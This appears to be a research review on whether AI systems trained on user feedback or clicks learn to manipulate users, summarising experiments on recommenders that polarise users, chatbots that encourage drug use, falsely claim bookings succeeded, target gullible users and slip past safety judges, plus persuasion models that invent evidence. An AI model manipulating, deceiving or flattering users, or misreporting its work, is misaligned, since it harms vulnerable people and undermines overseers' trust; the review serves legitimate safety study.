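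### Telling the AI not to manipulate

Instead of using a formula, a designer might tell the AI in ordinary words not to manipulate anyone. A commenter on a 2026 essay by Byrnes favours something like this, in which the user would order the AI not to do anything the user would consider manipulative, and to report borderline cases. Another commenter objected that an AI with another goal could steer the user away from asking the awkward question. The user might never see anything wrong, although anyone who had heard the plan in advance would have called it severe manipulation.

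Byrnes argues that no known definition separates manipulation from good advice, and that the everyday idea may be too confused to yield one. If a stranger lies to you about what a button does and you press it, you feel that the press came from the stranger's free will instead of yours. This way of thinking treats a person's wants as the start of the causal chain, but wants have causes too, from an empty stomach to yesterday's conversation. The better an AI can predict people, the less use it will have for a concept that depends on ignoring those causes.

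Byrnes adds that people tend to say "counsel" for influence they like and "manipulation" for influence they don't. Those who become good at influencing others mostly do so, and think of it as leadership or inspiration. He fears that an AI would do the same. It could gradually shift social norms towards whatever it wanted, while regarding each step as helpful advice.

One commenter thought the problem was easier than presented, since deception can be defined without free will, as one party causing another to believe something false and benefiting when the other acts on that belief. This definition covers the lie about the button, but not an AI that changes what someone cares about by choosing which truths to tell.

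Byrnes considers several substitutes and finds none he can use. One is to make the AI indifferent to what people end up believing. But he wants AI to explain important and unwelcome discoveries, and a teacher who doesn't care whether the pupil understands will teach badly. Another is to define manipulation as pushing people away from what they would conclude after unlimited time to reflect. He thinks this is worth considering, but he isn't sure such reflection has a definite result, and he doesn't know how to train an AI to care about it.

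Max Harms, who works on designing AI that accepts human correction, proposed a stopgap formula in 2024 that penalizes the AI for any difference between the human's values and what they would have been had the AI done nothing. Harms called this a bad choice because it would discourage the AI even from discussing the history of philosophy. Byrnes thought it was worse than that because it could penalize the AI even for stating plain facts.

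Harms replied in the comments that he had meant a person's ultimate values, not their plans. He had once planned to drive home through a small town and took a detour when he learned that an accident had closed the road, but he still wanted to get home. An AI built on this distinction could tell him that a store was closed, and he would stop wanting to drive there. It should not change how much he cares about pigs by telling him harrowing stories about their suffering, unless the story would cancel out some other pressure on him.

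Byrnes then added a note to his essay saying he might have overstated the point. He still can't use the stopgap, because he has no good idea how to give the kind of AI he studies such an abstract goal. The stopgap would also be hard to implement with current methods of learning preferences from behaviour. Carroll and colleagues note that these methods lump beliefs, moods and values together. Given only Alice's requests, such a method could learn that she used to refuse fast food and now orders it, but not whether she had changed her values, learned something about her health, or was just hungry.

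## Do trained systems act on the incentive? Recommenders and chatbots

An incentive in the objective doesn't determine what a trained system will do. One reader of Demski's essay on wireheading objected that both the easy and the hard problem rest on a misunderstanding of reinforcement learning. On this view, the training process uses reward to adjust an agent, strengthening whatever led to the reward. The agent need not want reward or even know that it exists. If it comes to care about making diamonds before it learns how its training works, it may keep caring about that and have no interest in manipulating whoever supplies the reward. The same reader was confident that skilful RLHF could instil good values without any special framework.

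Demski accepted part of this, agreeing that it isn't true by definition that agents seek control of their reward. But Demski still worried that training can't correct an agent that does, for much the same reason that button presses can't teach an AI to care about strawberries instead of the button.

The objection is strongest against the idea of an agent that values the user's approval and plans how to get it. It is weaker against manipulation that training simply reinforces, because this requires no plan and fits the sceptic's own account of how training works. The objection does cast doubt on whether manipulative behaviour will occur during training so that it can be reinforced, and only experiments can answer that.

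### Hidden and revealed incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines an incentive as present if a behaviour would improve the system's score. The incentive is revealed to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is hidden. A learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. For example, a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks would score higher if it drove away its least predictable readers. The incentive is present, but a learner that never sees how its choices affect who comes back may have no way to discover it. The change in readership would be an "auto-induced distributional shift", the paper's term for any change that a system causes in its own inputs.

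They devised simple "unit tests" to find out which training methods reveal such incentives. In one, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its current and previous choices.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the immediate reward by 0.5 but lowers the reward at the next step by 1. An agent built to maximize only its immediate reward should therefore defect. Cooperation counts as a failure here because it represents giving up reward now to change the world in a way that increases reward later, as a recommender might do by changing its users.

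Agents trained by an ordinary method passed the test, but they often failed once Krueger and his co-authors added an outer loop called population-based training. This loop runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. It tends to copy habitual cooperators, which earn 0 at each step, over habitual defectors, which earn −0.5, even though no individual learner has become far-sighted. The loop in this experiment tuned the learning rate, and an engineer who adds one just for that purpose might end up selecting for behaviour that the original method would never have learned.

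Even without an outer loop, a short-sighted version of Q-learning failed in three of five runs. Q-learning is a standard method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards. An agent in the habit of cooperating has usually just cooperated, so its experience makes cooperation look better than it is. So setting a short optimization horizon doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that when one learner makes a sacrifice, the next one gets the benefit. In the unit tests, this mostly brought cooperation back to near its ordinary level. It did not work well in a simulated news site, where each story shown increased a reader's interest in its topic, and readers came back more often if the top story suited them. There, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner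 and also changed the readers faster. Some change was certain because Krueger and colleagues had built it into the simulation. Population-based training increased that change only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, and reduced it at low accuracy.

### A recommender that polarizes its users

A recommender trained to maximize clicks over many steps has a more direct incentive to change its users. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call this user tampering. They define tampering as learnable if the recommender could gain by affecting the user's preferences. The recommender exploits it if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend under the same training if recommendations had no effect on preferences. Nobody can run this comparison on a commercial recommender,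 but a simulation can approximate it.

In their setup, a recommender shows a user 30 political posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Seeing posts from the opposing side makes users more likely to click on posts from their own, up to a 75% chance.

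The recommender learned a strategy with three stages. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying the user's political leaning. In the second quarter, it mainly showed left-wing users right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked on, and in the second half it showed them left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users and showed centrists what they liked.

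A rough calculation shows how this can increase total clicks. Each right-wing post shown to the strong left user reduces expected clicks by 0.3, so seven reduce them by 2.1. If those seven posts raise the user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts by more than 14 percentage points, 15 left-wing posts make up the loss. If posts had no effect on preferences, showing the seven right-wing posts would only lose clicks.

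The gain was small, however. A crude policy that chose sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the most successful one collected similar rewards. Still, the recommender settled on polarizing people every time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it. They had chosen a form of Q-learning that provably converges on the best policy, so the experiment shows more about what was optimal in their simulation than about what a commercial system would learn.

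They based the polarizing effect on research with real social media users, including work by the sociologist Christopher Bail. Such research bears only on whether a feed can change opinions. Showing tampering on a real platform would require evidence that users' preferences had changed, not just the posts they were shown, and that training had favoured particular posts because of that change.

### Chatbots trained on thumbs up and thumbs down

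*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed experiments on chatbots. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained chatbot from Meta. In each round it talked to simulated users, and a second language model, playing the user, rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, trained the chatbot on both, and repeated the process with the updated version. They ran the experiment in four settings.

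| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful urge the user already had | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking | Apparent success, as users couldn't see that the booking had failed | Claim to have made the booking, or cast doubt on whether the user wanted it |
| Advice | A pleasant experience after the user did something harmful | Leave out the risks, so that the user went ahead |
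| Politics | Agreement | Endorse even extreme views |

Before training, the chatbot behaved well apart from some lapses in the advice setting. Within a few rounds of training, it told a chef with a history of heroin addiction to take a small hit before a food critic's visit, and told a transplant patient that missing a dose of anti-rejection medicine wouldn't make much difference.

These results go some way towards answering the sceptic. The method explores only by random sampling, so it could reinforce nothing but replies the chatbot happened to produce, and safety training had made harmful ones rare. It found them anyway. Most conversations lasted one or two turns, so the chatbot didn't need a long-term scheme of the kind that MONA is meant to prevent. (The team also tried horizons of up to ten turns and saw no significant increase in harm, but the training was unstable.)

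When Williams and his co-authors gave the trained models a private scratchpad, they found some reasoning that looked like deliberate manipulation. More often, the scratchpads contained rationalizations for why the rewarded behavior was right. This is more consistent with training having selected the behavior than with the models having a hidden plan to win approval.

The team calls the behaviour "feedback gaming" rather than Everitt's "feedback tampering", which they think suggests a deeper and more lasting change in the user. The chef already wanted heroin, and the chatbot exploited his willingness to reward anyone who agreed with him. The advice setting comes closest to user maximization because the user is undecided and the chatbot gets better ratings later by influencing what the user does.

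### Targeting a small minority

In real therapy-like conversations, many people would presumably rate honest advice above encouragement to relapse. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users, only some of whom would reward harmful replies. The chatbot could see a short profile of each user, which described these "gameable" users as easily influenced. Even when gameable users were only 2% of all users, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating everyone else normally.

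One pair of profiles describes the same restaurant owner, who has been shouting at his staff and wife. The chatbot offers to help him look into the causes of his anger if his profile describes him as willing to, but advises him to shout more if it describes him as believing the chatbot is infallible.

In follow-up experiments, where half the users were gameable, the chatbot learned to identify them from an arbitrary sign, such as whether they liked red or blue, as readily as from a profile that mentioned gullibility. In the hardest versions, where users' opening messages differed only subtly or not at all, it could use their second message to tell them apart, but it made more mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

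### Safeguards that missed

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of keeping user feedback while removing the harm. First, they mixed in examples from standard safety datasets. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up 75% of the training data.

Adding safety data did make the chatbot look safer. On one benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, the original model scored 0.14, where lower is better. After therapy training with 2% gameable users it scored 0.13, so the test didn't detect the harm. The version with safety data, trained entirely on gameable users, scored 0.06 but still encouraged those users to harm themselves. General benchmarks contain few of the cues that trigger the behaviour, so a developer who relied on them could miss it.

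The second approach used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to veto harmful conversations before they entered the training data. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions tested was clearly the best. In the booking setting, vetoes stopped the chatbot from lying that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk people out of booking instead. For example, one user had wondered whether subtitles at a film festival would be tiring. After the booking tool failed, the chatbot agreed that they might be and suggested trying a shorter film first.

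The judge missed much of this subtler behaviour. In the therapy and politics settings, it caught most of the bad conversations, but the chatbot still learned to be harmful from borderline ones that the judge allowed. Such a filter has to detect how the ratings are shifting the chatbot's behaviour, as well as the worst examples.

### How far the simulations can be trusted

In these experiments, the booking tool always failed and harmful choices always led to good experiences. The researchers admit that both conditions are unrealistic, but argue that this matters less than it seems because a real chatbot would need only a few gameable users to learn from. This is a reasonable argument that the behaviour can arise, but it doesn't show how often it does. That would depend on how real people rate such replies and how easily a chatbot can tell gameable users from others.

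Similar experiments have found smaller effects. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot on simulated therapy conversations, varying the share of "biased" users, whose ratings could favour unethical advice. They then tested it on a separate benchmark for deception. The trained model was deceptive 27.9% of the time with no biased users, 30.5% or 31.1% with 10% biased users, depending on the training method, and 36.5% or 32.2% with only biased users. The rise of two or three points at 10% may be partly noise, since the rate under both methods was lower at 20% than at 10%, though Hu and colleagues present it as a warning. The results at higher shares are better evidence that bad feedback in one setting can make a model less honest in others.

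Training for an audience's approval can have the same effect even when nobody is asking for advice. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that simulated audiences preferred. Harmful content increased in nine of ten comparisons, despite instructions to be truthful. The largest increase was in one model's social media posts, where disinformation rose 189%, from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. Under the same training method, disinformation in the other model's social media posts fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

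El and Zou also checked whether success with simulated audiences carried over to people. People preferred the trained model's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). Training had raised misrepresentation in the model's sales pitches only from 2.3% to 2.6%, so most of its added appeal probably came from something other than false claims.

### Training a model to change someone's mind

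In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) reward a model directly for changing another party's belief. The model plays the prosecutor in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court, and tries to persuade a juror, played by another model, to convict. Its reward is the change in the juror's stated probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Each case comes with a fixed list of evidence, which makes invented claims fairly easy to spot.

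With a juror who started at 10%, training increased the average shift in belief from 0.49 to 0.86, out of a possible 0.9, for the smaller of the two main models. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts, but the reward did not depend on whether a method was honest.

Some of the inventions were not lies in the ordinary sense, because the models had become worse at recognizing what they had made up. Training had rewarded convincing claims, and when the researchers asked whether particular invented claims were true, models with more training were more likely to accept the same claims as genuine evidence.

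Teaching the models to detect fabrications made them almost perfectly accurate at detection but barely changed how they argued. Penalizing dishonest and coercive methods worked better. It cut the use of those methods by more than half, though the models then gained much less in persuasiveness. The best results came from combining penalties with guidance on acceptable methods and a small set of honest examples from a stronger model. Wei and colleagues needed a judge that could recognize the forbidden methods, and the fixed evidence lists made this easier than it would be in open conversation.

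### Deployed chatbots

Evidence from real products is harder to interpret, because outsiders rarely know how a company trained its model. Williams and his co-authors point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimize for user feedback. They say engagement training could explain the behaviour in one of these cases, but they can't test this because they lack the necessary access to the model.

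In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The company later said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because several things changed at once, we can't tell how much of the flattery came from user feedback. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway, partly because users in a small trial seemed to like it.
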